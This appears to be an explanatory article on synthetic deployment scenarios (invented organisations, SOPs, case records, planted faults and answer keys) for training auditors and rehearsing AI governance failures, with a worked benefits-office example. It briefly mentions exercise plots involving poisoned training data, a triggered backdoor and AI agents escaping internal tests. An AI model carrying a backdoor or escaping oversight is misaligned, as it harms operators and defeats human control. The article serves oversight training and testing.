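# Synthetic deployment scenarios for rehearsing AI governance failures

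## What is a synthetic deployment scenario, and what is it for?

A synthetic deployment scenario describes an invented organisation that uses an AI system. It includes the organisation's written procedures and case records, and is made for training or testing. For example, an auditor might read how staff at a fictional benefits office should check the AI system's decisions, compare that with what they did in a few dozen claims, and try to work out what problem the scenario's designers planted.

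Other fields used similar methods first. Armies play war games, hospitals stage mock emergencies, and bank supervisors calculate how lenders would fare in hypothetical recessions. The method is new to AI and there is little direct evidence about it, so much of the evidence about its value comes from those other fields and may not carry over.

### What the folder contains

A full scenario has seven parts:

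- The organisation profile sets out what the organisation does, who works there and who reports to whom. Without it a reader cannot tell whether a missing signature matters.
- The description of the AI system covers its inputs and outputs, how much it decides on its own and where it tends to fail. A reviewer needs this to judge whether the staff are watching for the right errors.
- Standard operating procedures (SOPs) are the organisation's written instructions for recurring tasks. They fix what ought to happen: who reviews a recommendation, how quickly, and when to pass it upwards.
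- Case records show what did happen. Each is the file on one decision or event, with its log entries and correspondence.
- Planted faults are defects that the designers put into the procedures or the records on purpose. One might be a rule that leaves nobody responsible for appeals, another an approval logged four seconds after the file was opened.
- The answer key lists every planted fault and what a competent reviewer should conclude from it. This is what makes scoring possible.
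- Timed new information, which exercise designers call "injects", arrives while people are working: a complaint, say, or a call from a journalist. It forces them to decide before they know everything.

Many exercises leave something out. A training folder can do without injects, and a crisis exercise often has no answer key.

The documents also have to agree with one another except where the designers intended a conflict. *OrgForge* (2026), a system for generating invented company records, addresses this problem. A single incident should appear in a chat thread, a work ticket, a written review and an invoice, but a language model writing those documents does not reliably keep the facts consistent across them. A reviewer who correctly flags an accidental contradiction loses marks because it is not one of the faults the designers planted.

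### Governance failures and model failures

A model failure, the more familiar of the two ideas, occurs when the AI system itself produces a bad output. British social workers described one to researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. According to Social Work Today, a transcription tool's summary of a meeting included suicidal ideation that the client had never mentioned.

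A governance failure is a failure of the people, rules or checks around an AI system, whether or not the system malfunctions. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), documented one in which the software did just what its builders intended. Until April 2022 the law said that officials "must" reduce or cancel the payments of job seekers who persistently missed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed that to "may", so officials now had to consider each person's circumstances first. Nobody changed the software. Once an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, it cancelled the payment as before, and 964 people lost their income support in this way. (The software followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning, but the same gap could open around an AI system.)

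The cause was an ordinary misunderstanding between the employment department's policy team and its lawyers. The policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied. Two agencies ran quality checks, but neither noticed the problem. One of those checks was meant to find decisions without support in the law, but the agency running it assumed the automatic step was lawful.

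A designer could copy this fault almost unchanged into a fictional office. The scenario would include a new law, an old SOP, and case records that all look regular. A reviewer who only compared the records with the SOP would miss the fault.

Model failures and governance failures often occur in the same file. The transcription tools require a social worker to sign off the text before it can move forward. Yet CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care, noted in its summary of the same study that some staff spend an hour checking while others skim in minutes under extreme time pressure. Inventing a sentence is a model failure, but letting it into the client's record because nobody had time to read it is a governance failure. A good answer key lists the two separately because the first calls for a better tool and the second for more time to check.

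### Audits and oversight designs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a process in which someone qualified systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then gives assurance, based on that evidence, that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An AI audit examines how an organisation builds or uses AI, and the auditor is whoever carries it out. The paper recommends that independent outsiders with no commercial or political ties audit the companies that develop the most capable models. It does not cover organisations that only use other people's models, such as a benefits office, so its definition is more useful here than its recommendations. Such organisations may also use their own internal auditors.

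Brundage and colleagues separate verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or analysing how a system or organisation performs). A scenario gives practice in both. The SOP may contain the claim that a person reviews every rejection, which the auditor can verify from the records. Judging whether that review is any good is evaluation. Some of the evidence on their list can't be supplied as documents, such as interviews, casual conversations with employees and walkthroughs of a task from start to finish. The designers must find people to play the staff or do without this evidence.

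An oversight design is the arrangement of who checks an AI system's work, when, with what information and with what power to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe something close to this under the name "oversight architecture", and they break successful oversight into conditions that can fail separately:

- The relevant information reaches the overseers in time.
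- They notice the signs of trouble in it.
- They interpret those signs correctly.
- They have the authority, skill and willingness to step in.
- An intervention that would help is available and practicable.

An oversight arrangement can be badly designed even if the reviewer is skilled, because the reviewer may never see the log that shows the fault or may have no power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting these arrangements, including standard operating procedures and escalation pathways. When they filled it in for an AI system used in hiring, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the job to the other, which is the kind of weakness a scenario designer can plant.

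### Three uses, and why the evidence for one does not cover the others

People use these scenarios to train auditors and other reviewers, to test an oversight design, and to rehearse a crisis. All three uses were relevant to the Australian case. Nobody noticed the unlawful cancellations for seventeen months, until outside lawyers advising on a separate issue did. Training might have taught a reviewer to check cancellations against the law as well as the SOP. A test of the oversight design, with a few unlawful cancellations planted among lawful ones, might have shown that the routine checks could not detect them. After the lawyers' warning, it took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. A crisis rehearsal deals with that period by working through who may stop the system, how certain they need to be, and whom they should tell.

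Scenarios test different things depending on their use. In training, they test a person's skill, and the most important result is transfer, meaning that people apply what they learned in the exercise to their real work. Scenarios for evaluating an oversight design test the design itself, so the participants should be the ordinary reviewers, with their usual workload and their usual view of the files. Crisis rehearsals mostly test coordination and judgement. The facilitator guide to the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian kit of discussion exercises about AI, instructs organisers to tell participants that the session is about learning, not assessment, and warns against steering towards a single correct outcome. That advice is sensible for a rehearsal, but it means that the session cannot measure how many faults a team would catch.

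Suppose that auditors find half the planted faults in one invented office and, after a course, four-fifths of those in the next. They have become better at auditing invented offices, and perhaps real ones too, but that needs separate evidence. The result also doesn't show whether the office's clerks would have caught any of the faults, because the auditors had every document in one folder and the clerks may see only a recommendation and a button.

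A good result can also be misread. Clerks who catch nine planted cases out of ten may already have been good at their jobs and learned nothing from the test. A management team that agrees on a good response within the hour has shown that it can respond once somebody announces the problem, as the facilitator does in a crisis exercise. It has not shown that it would notice the problem unprompted, which was the hard part in Australia.

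### Why invent an organisation at all

Real files would be more realistic than synthetic ones, but they are hard to get. Much of what an auditor needs to see is legitimately confidential, as Brundage and colleagues stress, and case files on benefits or illness contain a lot of private information about other people. Reviewers also can't rely on real failures for training, because serious ones are rare in any one organisation and a reviewer may work for years without seeing one.

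The strongest reason to use synthetic cases is that they make it possible to measure how well reviewers detect faults. The detection rate is the share of faulty cases that reviewers flag, so calculating it requires knowing how many cases are faulty. A reviewer who finds 12 in a real archive may have found 12 out of 12 or 12 out of 60. If a synthetic set contains 20 faulty cases and 50 sound ones, a reviewer who finds 12 of the faulty cases has a detection rate of 60%. If the reviewer also flags 5 of the sound cases, the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases flagged, is 10%. Neither rate can be calculated for real files unless somebody already knows whether each one is faulty.

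For example, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested a way of monitoring AI agents in financial auditing, using 120 bundles of documents from a fictional manufacturer with errors planted in a controlled way. The 100 planted errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean baseline. Nobody could have shown this with real documents, because the errors would have passed as sound paperwork and the monitoring would have seemed to work.

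Invented records are necessary when real ones are confidential, but that confidentiality also makes the invented ones hard to check. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) describes invented audit files. Their makers asked fifteen auditors what information they use, then had auditors review the files for implausible content. Even so, auditors and financial experts could not always tell whether a detail, such as the share of raw material a mid-sized factory wastes, was realistic without looking at real documents, which were too sensitive to share.

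### How this differs from neighbouring methods

Tests of an AI model on its own also use prepared inputs, and often known answers. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that assessments before deployment cover the failures that testers anticipate, under controlled conditions. Brundage and colleagues warn of what they call abstraction error, which is judging a whole organisation by one part of it. If somebody relaxes a filter after the test, or switches on a new tool for some users, the test result no longer describes what people are using. A synthetic deployment scenario includes the organisation in the test, but its designers can still plant only the faults they have thought of.

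A regulatory sandbox involves a real product. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS on the European Union's AI rules, describes it as a supervised environment for AI providers. EU member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up their own, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A sandbox can reveal problems that no designer would have imagined, but there is no complete list of the problems to check against, so no one can tell what share the supervisors missed.

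Incident investigators start with something that has gone wrong and work backwards to its cause. Sidhu and colleagues say this requires technical information, such as logs of permission changes and of what users and AI agents did. It also requires organisational information, namely documented safeguards, risk registers, and the pathways for approval and escalation. The designers of a synthetic scenario instead start with the cause and write the records it would have left behind. They can also include near misses, which the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes because it requires harm to have occurred.

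The exercise most similar to a synthetic deployment scenario may be the "proof drill" proposed in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026). A team takes one recent, real case and tries to reassemble its timestamped records and approvals within a fixed time. This takes little effort and shows whether the paper trail is usable. As with the sandbox, nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

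### Three questions to ask of any exercise

Does the exercise contain the faults that matter? Do people act in it as they would at work? Does anything change afterwards?

Past scandals are an obvious source of faults for scenario designers. *GPS-Bench* (2026) classes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme of unlawful welfare debts and the British Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software as failures of verification. In the same work, a classifier of governance failures improved from 75% to 83% accuracy on new cases when it was also given older examples from outside AI. The gain is modest, but it suggests that old failures are a reasonable guide to new ones.

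The public record of AI incidents is a less reliable guide. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 incidents and found that over 93% lacked basic elements of governance beforehand, such as monitoring systems and response plans. But the cases come from a public database, and only 24 were detected internally. Organisations with working monitoring will often catch their failures early and fix them privately, so those failures don't appear in the database. Anyone who builds scenarios from that record will include many missing response plans and perhaps too few faults like the Australian one, where the checks existed but rested on a false assumption.

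People who know that a folder contains faults read it more suspiciously than they would at work. A social worker who skims a transcript on a busy afternoon may well take the full hour in an exercise, which would make the oversight design look more effective than it is. The exercise could also make the design look less effective, because participants in an invented office lack the local knowledge that helps people notice an odd entry, and nobody suffers if they miss it. If the scenario includes a working AI system, that system may not behave as it would in real use.

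Making changes afterwards is the easiest of the three to forget, because a session that ends with a list of agreed actions feels finished. The Australian amendments of 2022 required the head of the employment department to establish a framework of protections for job seekers using digital services. Officials drafted the framework and consulted on it, but it was still not in force when the Ombudsman reported more than three years later.

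## Who already rehearses AI governance failures, and what has come of it?

Governments, regulators and AI companies have been rehearsing AI failures since at least 2024. Nearly all of them use tabletop exercises, guided discussions where participants say what they would do as an invented event unfolds. A session may take an hour or an afternoon. Few of these exercises include anything like a full set of invented procedures and case records, so they are better described as similar to synthetic deployment scenarios than as examples of them.

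### An hour with the Australian kit

*Test your scenario*, the discussion kit from Australia's National AI Centre, is the easiest to examine because anyone can download the guide. The Centre first published it in January 2026 for organisations that use AI or plan to. It contains three fictional cases, which the Centre developed with some help from AI. In one, a chatbot called Sam saves time but starts giving customers misleading information. In another, a tool that screens job applicants raises concerns about discrimination. The third, "The winning application", concerns a bid for grant money that somebody wrote with the help of generative AI, and some of its references and statements are wrong.

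The grant case is the most interesting of the three because things turned out well. Two weeks beforehand, a facilitator, who needn't be senior or an expert, picks the case and gathers a group of three to five people, counting the facilitator. They can be staff, executives, board members or a mixture. Everyone reads the Centre's "essential AI practices", its basic guidance on using AI responsibly, but only the facilitator sees the case before the day. The hour then runs roughly like this:

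- For the first 10 minutes the facilitator explains that the aim is to find gaps in systems and not to blame individuals, then shows the case on a screen and reads it aloud.
- The group discusses it for 10 minutes. The prompts cover who is accountable for work done with AI, how anyone checks its accuracy when time is short, where human review comes in, what the organisation ought to disclose, and what it expects of its board, executives and staff.
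- For the next 30 minutes the facilitator brings in the injects one at a time, to raise the pressure. The Centre lets facilitators adapt the discussion but asks them to use the injects as written.
- In the last 10 minutes the group settles on up to three priority issues, and on one to three actions that it could realistically get moving within a few months.

The kit includes a reporting template for the insights and next steps, and the facilitator sends round a short summary afterwards.

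The best part of the guide may be its advice on vague answers. If somebody says "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The grant application is invented, but the policy is the participants' own, so a team that can't answer has found a real gap. An auditor working through a fictional benefits office can't find a real gap this way, because everything in the folder is invented.

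The National AI Centre also anticipates that participants in the grant case may look for a culprit, or play the problem down because the outcome was positive. The facilitator then has to bring them back to verification and disclosure. This is worth practising because an organisation's checks have failed in the same way whether or not a false citation loses it the grant.

The kit does not test whether teams can detect a problem, because the facilitator announces it. The guide has no instruction for teams to send their results to the Centre, so outsiders can't tell what gaps they found or whether they closed them. The guide also includes no evidence that teams make fewer mistakes after a session.

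In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a role-play of the same length. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) gives an example in which a data scientist discovers that a deepfake detector is biased while people are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The slides contain no results from these sessions. Because it can take weeks to work out why an AI system failed, In-Q-Tel advises every organisation to decide before deployment what it will do with the system in the meantime, which it calls a short-term containment plan. Such a plan might have helped Australian officials, who took ten months to pause the unlawful benefit cancellations.

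Brennen also cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 that reached the media. In 95% of them, nobody was attacking the system. The figure is old, and AI has become much better at hacking since, so the share of deliberate incidents has probably risen. It is still striking that most of the larger exercises, including those that governments run, are about attacks.

### CISA's exercises and the playbook they fed

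In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI exercise, about a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. It ran the exercise through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, more than 50 experts spent four hours on it at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They came from US and foreign government offices and from companies including Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. CISA did not release details at the time, which is normal for such exercises, but later put scenario materials on its website.

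Participants described the benefits in fairly modest terms. Clayton Romans, an associate director at the collaborative, told Axios that the session helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies when something goes wrong with AI, and the companies work out whom to contact in government. Kyle Wilhoit of the security firm Palo Alto Networks said it had helped to identify threats that might be coming. A list of contacts goes out of date as people change jobs, but it is a specific gain that an organisation can't easily get by reading.

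CISA announced that the exercise would support a playbook for AI security incidents, due by the end of 2024. A second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, as described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, two weeks late. Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, said in the CISA press release that about 150 specialists from the two exercises had shaped it.

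The playbook covers how companies can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. Everything companies do under it is voluntary. Trying out a draft on its future users is a good use of an exercise, since people usually notice an unclear instruction as soon as they have to follow it. The obvious sign that the playbook works would be companies sharing incidents sooner or in more detail than before, but CISA gives no figures on this in its account of the exercises.

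The series also seems to have ended once the agency published the playbook. The agency promised to update the playbook periodically, but its page about the series lists no exercise after the second and still describes the playbook as forthcoming.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a more elaborate exercise for the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. It divided players into crisis cells, where they introduced themselves as specialists in cybersecurity or AI. In a mock ANSSI news bulletin, a presenter announced that researchers had found a critical flaw in a widely used open-source AI assistant, and that attackers might already be exploiting it.

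ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), a briefing for facilitators only, describes a scenario that the players did not know in full. The invented victims include an airport, Northgate National, and an investment firm, Novatrade Capital. Attackers are in position before play begins, and then opportunists and a state-backed attacker strike. The plot includes poisoned training data and a hidden backdoor that somebody later triggers.

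This comes closer to an answer key than anything in the Australian kit. The organisers know what has happened and the players have to piece it together, so an observer could record whether and how quickly a team realised that somebody had tampered with the training data. ANSSI's aim, however, was to strengthen cooperation between the two kinds of specialist.

### The RAND games in three European capitals

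The exercises at CISA and ANSSI were mostly for specialists. RAND, an American research organisation, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, to run exercises on a similar subject for the senior officials who would have to advise ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a Cabinet.

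The exercise followed a RAND format called "Day After" and had two turns. In the first, criminals are using a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company behind FlowGPT, so it has some influence over the company. In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same capabilities, few safety restrictions, and open weights. Anyone can download and run it, so the government's influence over one company no longer helps.

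Shamir and colleagues report that the officials lacked clear triggers for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. Without a baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The officials found that giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

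The finding about triggers is the most convincing because it is based on something the officials did in the room. The lack of triggers is also a governance failure, and it resembles the months of delay in Australia.

Some of the other lessons may owe more to the script. The designers made the government a backer of FlowGPT, and the officials found it politically difficult to act against the company. The government in the game had no trustworthy way of its own to evaluate the model, and the officials came away wanting independent technical capacity. Both conclusions could easily be right, but the players would have had trouble reaching any others, so the exercise adds little evidence for them beyond the designers' own beliefs. Agreement between the three countries adds little too, because all three groups played the same scenario.

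The recommendations are at least concrete. For example, Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from AI developers. The idea is useful, but somebody could have had it without an exercise. The argument for holding an exercise is that officials who have spent a session short of information may take the idea more seriously, but nobody has yet checked whether these officials did.

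### What the AI companies rehearse

AI companies run their own rehearsals, mostly in private. Axios reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were gaming out what would follow a catastrophe involving AI (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services or the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with a criminal who finds an unexpected use for a public model, or with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests.

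Curi describes the planning as largely political. The executives expect the public and politicians to turn on the industry. They also think Congress has no chance of passing regulation now but would act after a disaster. They want to influence what it does, so their main activity is educating its members. An OpenAI spokesperson described broader "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and said the company does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

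Besides rehearsing their public relations, the companies may well practise shutting systems down but not talk about it. But the exercises that Curi describes start after the disaster, when it is too late to ask who should have caught the problem and with what authority. An escape from internal testing would be a governance failure at the company itself, and a rehearsal of it would have to start earlier, with the first odd entry in a log.

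Secrecy also prevents other organizations from learning from these rehearsals. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. If they are right, hospitals, banks and power companies could benefit from what the AI companies have learned about their own weak points.

### Financial regulators and the 2027 test

Financial regulators already run exercises regularly, and they now plan to add AI to them. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October 2026 that the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). One worry is that AI shortens the time between finding a software weakness and exploiting it. Another is that many institutions depend on the same suppliers, so one incident can spread. The G7's cyber experts completed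 a simulation of a large cross-border cyberattack in May, but the AI exercises have no date yet.

The Bank of England tests whether financial firms could keep essential services going, or restore them, after a severe disruption. Its better-known stress tests assess whether banks have enough capital to absorb losses. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, it will invite systemically important firms in rotation, and taking part is voluntary. In the 2024 test, firms modelled the effects of hypothetical disruptions, supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond.

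The 2026 test, which began in April, concerns the failure of a cloud computing provider. The next one will include a frontier AI scenario. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will examine how AI-related disruption could threaten financial stability, and how individual firms and the whole sector would respond and recover. A separate exercise, scheduled for December 2026, covers how the authorities themselves would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once. As recently as the summer, UK Finance, the banking trade body, had described the Bank as still considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational testing.

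Demand from the industry is easy to find. Business Quarter reported that 88% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee adds a concern closer to governance in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), where it notes that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

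It is not yet clear how much the test will cover that second concern, as the public description focuses more on hackers. A scenario in which hackers use AI to take down a payment system would test whether a bank can recover, but would reveal little about how well its staff supervise the bank's own AI. If the bank's own agent started approving the wrong payments instead, the scenario would test both.

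Of these organisers, only the Bank of England has a record of an exercise changing a rule. Its 2022 test involved corrupted data in a retail payments scheme. The Bank says the Financial Policy Committee used the results to revise its "impact tolerance" for payments and settlement, the standard it sets for how much disruption the system should be able to bear. The test did not involve AI, so it shows only that this kind of exercise can affect policy when the organiser also writes the policy. The Bank plans to publish findings from the 2026 test in summer 2027. On the same timetable, findings from the AI test would follow in summer 2028.

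The Bank may also include AI in a different exercise, which follows a shock through the whole financial system. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), officials were discussing AI-driven turmoil as a possible theme for the next round. One fear is that AI agents trading in the markets would all react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. At the time of the report, the Bank had made no decision.

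### Sorting the exercises by use

| Exercise | Main use | Who takes part | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian kit | Training and crisis rehearsal | 3 to 5 colleagues, for an hour | Each team's own list of actions |
| In-Q-Tel role-play | Training | Players in a 60-minute session | No published results |
| CISA exercises | Crisis rehearsal, then a test of a draft playbook | About 150 specialists in all; the first session took four hours | A voluntary playbook |
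| ANSSI exercise | Crisis rehearsal | Specialists in cybersecurity and AI | Reusable scripts and briefings |
| RAND games | Crisis rehearsal | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | A report with recommendations |
| AI companies' rehearsals | Crisis rehearsal | Executives and staff | Little that is public |
| G7 exercises | Crisis rehearsal | Not announced | Planned, with no date |
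| Bank of England, 2027 | Test of resilience | Systemically important firms that volunteer | Planned |

Most of these exercises rehearse crises, and none of the organisers reports a measured effect on how people or organisations performed afterwards. They report what participants said, what they recommended, or what document the exercise produced. These are real results, and CISA's playbook might not exist in its present form without the exercises.

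In the second column, CISA tested a document and the Bank will test whether firms can recover, but no exercise in the table mixes faulty cases with sound ones and counts how many of the faulty ones the ordinary reviewers catch. That would be the most direct test of an oversight design, but it would take more preparation than a discussion because somebody has to write the cases.

Checking what came of the discussions would be easier. The National AI Centre could ask teams after six months how many of their one to three actions they had finished. RAND could check in a year whether Germany, the Netherlands or France has decided when an AI incident counts as a national crisis.

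## How is an invented organisation built so that its faults can be found and scored?

Designers build a synthetic deployment scenario in roughly seven steps. They choose failures from real incidents, write the organisation and its oversight design, write the SOPs, generate the case records, plant the faults, write the answer key, and ask outsiders to try the result. They can revise earlier steps, but the order matters because, for example, confirming a decision too early is a fault only if a procedure has already set the right time.

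Westmere Benefits Office, invented here for illustration, pays income support. Its AI system compares the earnings that claimants report with payroll data and recommends which payments to suspend. The folder contains the records of all 200 recommendations from one March. Forty of those records contain a planted fault, with ten faults of each of four kinds.

### Choose failures that have happened

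Reports on real failures are a better source of faults than the designer's imagination. Designers who invent faults tend to invent ingenious ones, such as two swapped digits in a claim number that send a file to the wrong team. A reviewer may never meet such a fault at work, so learning to find it is of little use. For a benefits office, the most useful source may be the report of Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

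From 2015 to 2019, a government scheme called Robodebt used automation to find and recover welfare overpayments. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but employers often reported only an annual total to the tax office. The system spread that total evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If they had properly claimed benefits in the second half, they appeared to have been overpaid, and the system raised a debt unless they could show otherwise. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to the Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

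Each of Westmere's faults has a relative in that overview:

| Westmere's fault (ten records each) | Its relative in Robodebt |
|---|---|
| The caseworker's confirmation comes before the file was open | Officers used to examine the file before raising a debt, but the new scheme aimed to remove them from the process |
| No reason recorded | Debt notices did not explain the calculation |
| An appeal never forwarded | The department running the scheme should have referred tribunal rulings against it to the department responsible for welfare law, but generally did not |
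| A new model version in use without sign-off | The online system went into full use without a proper evaluation of the pilot |

The Commission's 57 recommendations are another good source, because many describe a fault in enough detail to copy. For example, the Commission wanted staff to contact claimants before removing a vulnerability indicator, which is a flag on the file of someone who may struggle to deal with the agency. A designer could plant a flag that expires automatically. The Commission also recommended that officials who receive draft legal advice either have the lawyers finalise it within three months or record why they did not.

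When no documented incident supports a plausible fault, designers can ask a few experienced reviewers what tends to go wrong in such an office, without mentioning the fault. If none of them brings it up, the designers should probably remove it.

### Write the office and its oversight design

An invented office needs people who are clearly responsible for checking the AI system, or a reviewer can't tell who failed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight, and Westmere has somebody in each:

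- Real-time oversight means checking single outputs and stopping bad ones before they do harm. Three caseworkers, who also handle new claims, confirm or reject each recommendation before a payment stops.
- Systemic oversight means watching how the system performs over many cases and changing it if necessary. The service manager tracks how often caseworkers reject recommendations, and signs off new versions of the model.
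- Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer checks a sample of cases each month, including whether the appeals clerk sent appeals on to the independent Appeals Panel.

Early confirmations and missing reasons are failures of real-time oversight, the unsigned model version is a systemic failure, and the lost appeals are a compliance failure. Spreading the faults out like this is useful because if every fault belonged to a caseworker, reviewers would learn to look for little besides careless junior staff.

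The organisation profile should also include the workload. Westmere's caseworkers together handled about nine recommendations a day over the 22 working days in March, which is manageable. If they had handled ninety a day, a good reviewer would attribute hasty confirmations to whoever set the staffing level, and the answer key would have to reflect that.

### Write procedures that somebody can break

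Here is an excerpt from Westmere's SOP on suspensions:

> 4.1 The caseworker opens the claim file and reads the evidence before confirming or rejecting the system's recommendation.
>
> 4.2 The caseworker records a reason for the decision other than "Agree with system".
>
> 4.3 The appeals clerk forwards every appeal to the Appeals Panel within five working days of its arrival, unless the claimant withdraws it.
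>
> 4.4 Nobody uses a new version of the model until the service manager has signed the release register.

Each clause names a person and an action, and most also set an order or a deadline. This makes a breach easy to prove. If clause 4.3 told the clerk to forward appeals "promptly", two competent reviewers could disagree about an appeal that took eight days. Real procedures are often that vague, but a designer should include vagueness only as a deliberate fault.

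The full SOP also needs many clauses that nobody breaks, because an SOP with only these four would be a list of the faults to look for.

### Generate records that agree with one another

Writing 200 files by hand takes a long time, so designers are likely to use a language model. A model writes plausible text one document at a time, filling in any detail the prompt leaves open, and it may fill in the same detail differently in the next document. For example, the log might record a claimant's contact as a phone call on Tuesday, while the letter describes it as a visit on Wednesday.

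Showing the model all the earlier documents before it writes the next one can make the documents more consistent with each other without making them much more accurate. *OrgForge*, the open-source generator of company records, tested this on ten simulated incidents. Agreement on names, ticket numbers and technical components rose from 0.65 out of 1 when the model wrote each document separately from the same brief to 0.85 when it could see the earlier ones. Fidelity to the facts in the brief hardly changed, going from 0.53 to 0.54. If the model made something up in the first document, it repeated it in the others, which *OrgForge* calls "consistent hallucination".

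In an exercise, this could be worse than a contradiction between the files. The files are consistent with one another and conflict only with the answer key, so a careful reviewer reaches the conclusion the files support and is marked wrong.

OrgForge avoids the problem by having an ordinary program, the engine, decide what happened. Language models may suggest events and write them up, but they don't control the facts. A simulated day works like this:

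1. Language models acting as department planners look at the state of the company and propose events in a fixed format.
2. A validator checks each proposal against set rules. Everyone named must exist, for instance, and there can be no office celebration while the company's systems are failing.
3. The engine carries out the approved events and adds each one to a permanent log, with its time, the people involved and the facts.
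4. A language model receives the relevant facts and writes the chat message, ticket or email. The engine never takes facts back out of that text.

If the model still gets something wrong, the mistake stays in one document and the log remains correct, so the log can serve as the basis of an answer key.

OrgForge also gives each simulated employee a separate clock. When employees interact, the engine moves all their clocks to the latest time among them, so nobody can reply to a message before it arrives. Westmere would need something like this because an early confirmation is just two log entries in the wrong order, and a reviewer could not tell an accidental one from a planted one.

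In the same test, OrgForge's documents scored 0.99 for agreement and 0.996 for fidelity. The advantage is probably real, but its size is hard to judge. For the agreement score, the developer compared OrgForge's documents with the event log but compared the other methods' documents with each other. The fidelity score also accepts numbers within 15% of the right one, so a payroll entry of £412 would match a letter that gives the figure as £460, a difference an auditor would flag. A benefits scenario needs an exact check of every amount and date. No human reviewers took part in the test, so it can't show whether the documents are believable.

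When a simulated employee reviews a colleague's work, the engine reads the verdict from a separate field and ignores the written comment. A comment full of praise can therefore accompany a formal rejection, which looks like a contradiction to the reader even though the log is correct.

OrgForge simulates a software company. Its sample run covered 60 days at a firm that began with 41 employees, and produced 4,788 documents. It can currently generate only technical breakdowns as incidents, and its developer lists regulated industries as future work, so Westmere's designers would have to adapt it or build a smaller version of the idea. For 200 cases, a spreadsheet may be enough. Each row would hold every name, date and amount in one case. A script would produce the log entries from that row, and a language model would write only the letters and notes. A second script would then check every figure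 in the prose against the spreadsheet.

### Plant the faults without marking them

Here are two of Westmere's records:

| Entry | Case 014 (sound) | Case 121 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3 March, 09:12, model version 2.3: suspend. Payroll shows £412 for February; claimant reported £180 | 19 March, 10:05, model version 2.4: suspend. Payroll shows £655 for February; claimant reported £0 |
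| File opened | 3 March, 10:41:07 | 19 March, 14:26:31 |
| Recommendation confirmed | 3 March, 10:52:40 | 19 March, 14:26:19 |
| Reason | "Rang employer. Second job began 2 Feb, not declared." | "Feb payslip in file shows undeclared wages." |
| Appeal | None | Received 26 March, forwarded 30 March |

In case 121, the caseworker confirmed the suspension twelve seconds before opening the file. The rest of the record is in order, with a sensible reason and an appeal sent on time, and the suspension may even have been correct. A reviewer who reads the reason but not the times will pass the case.

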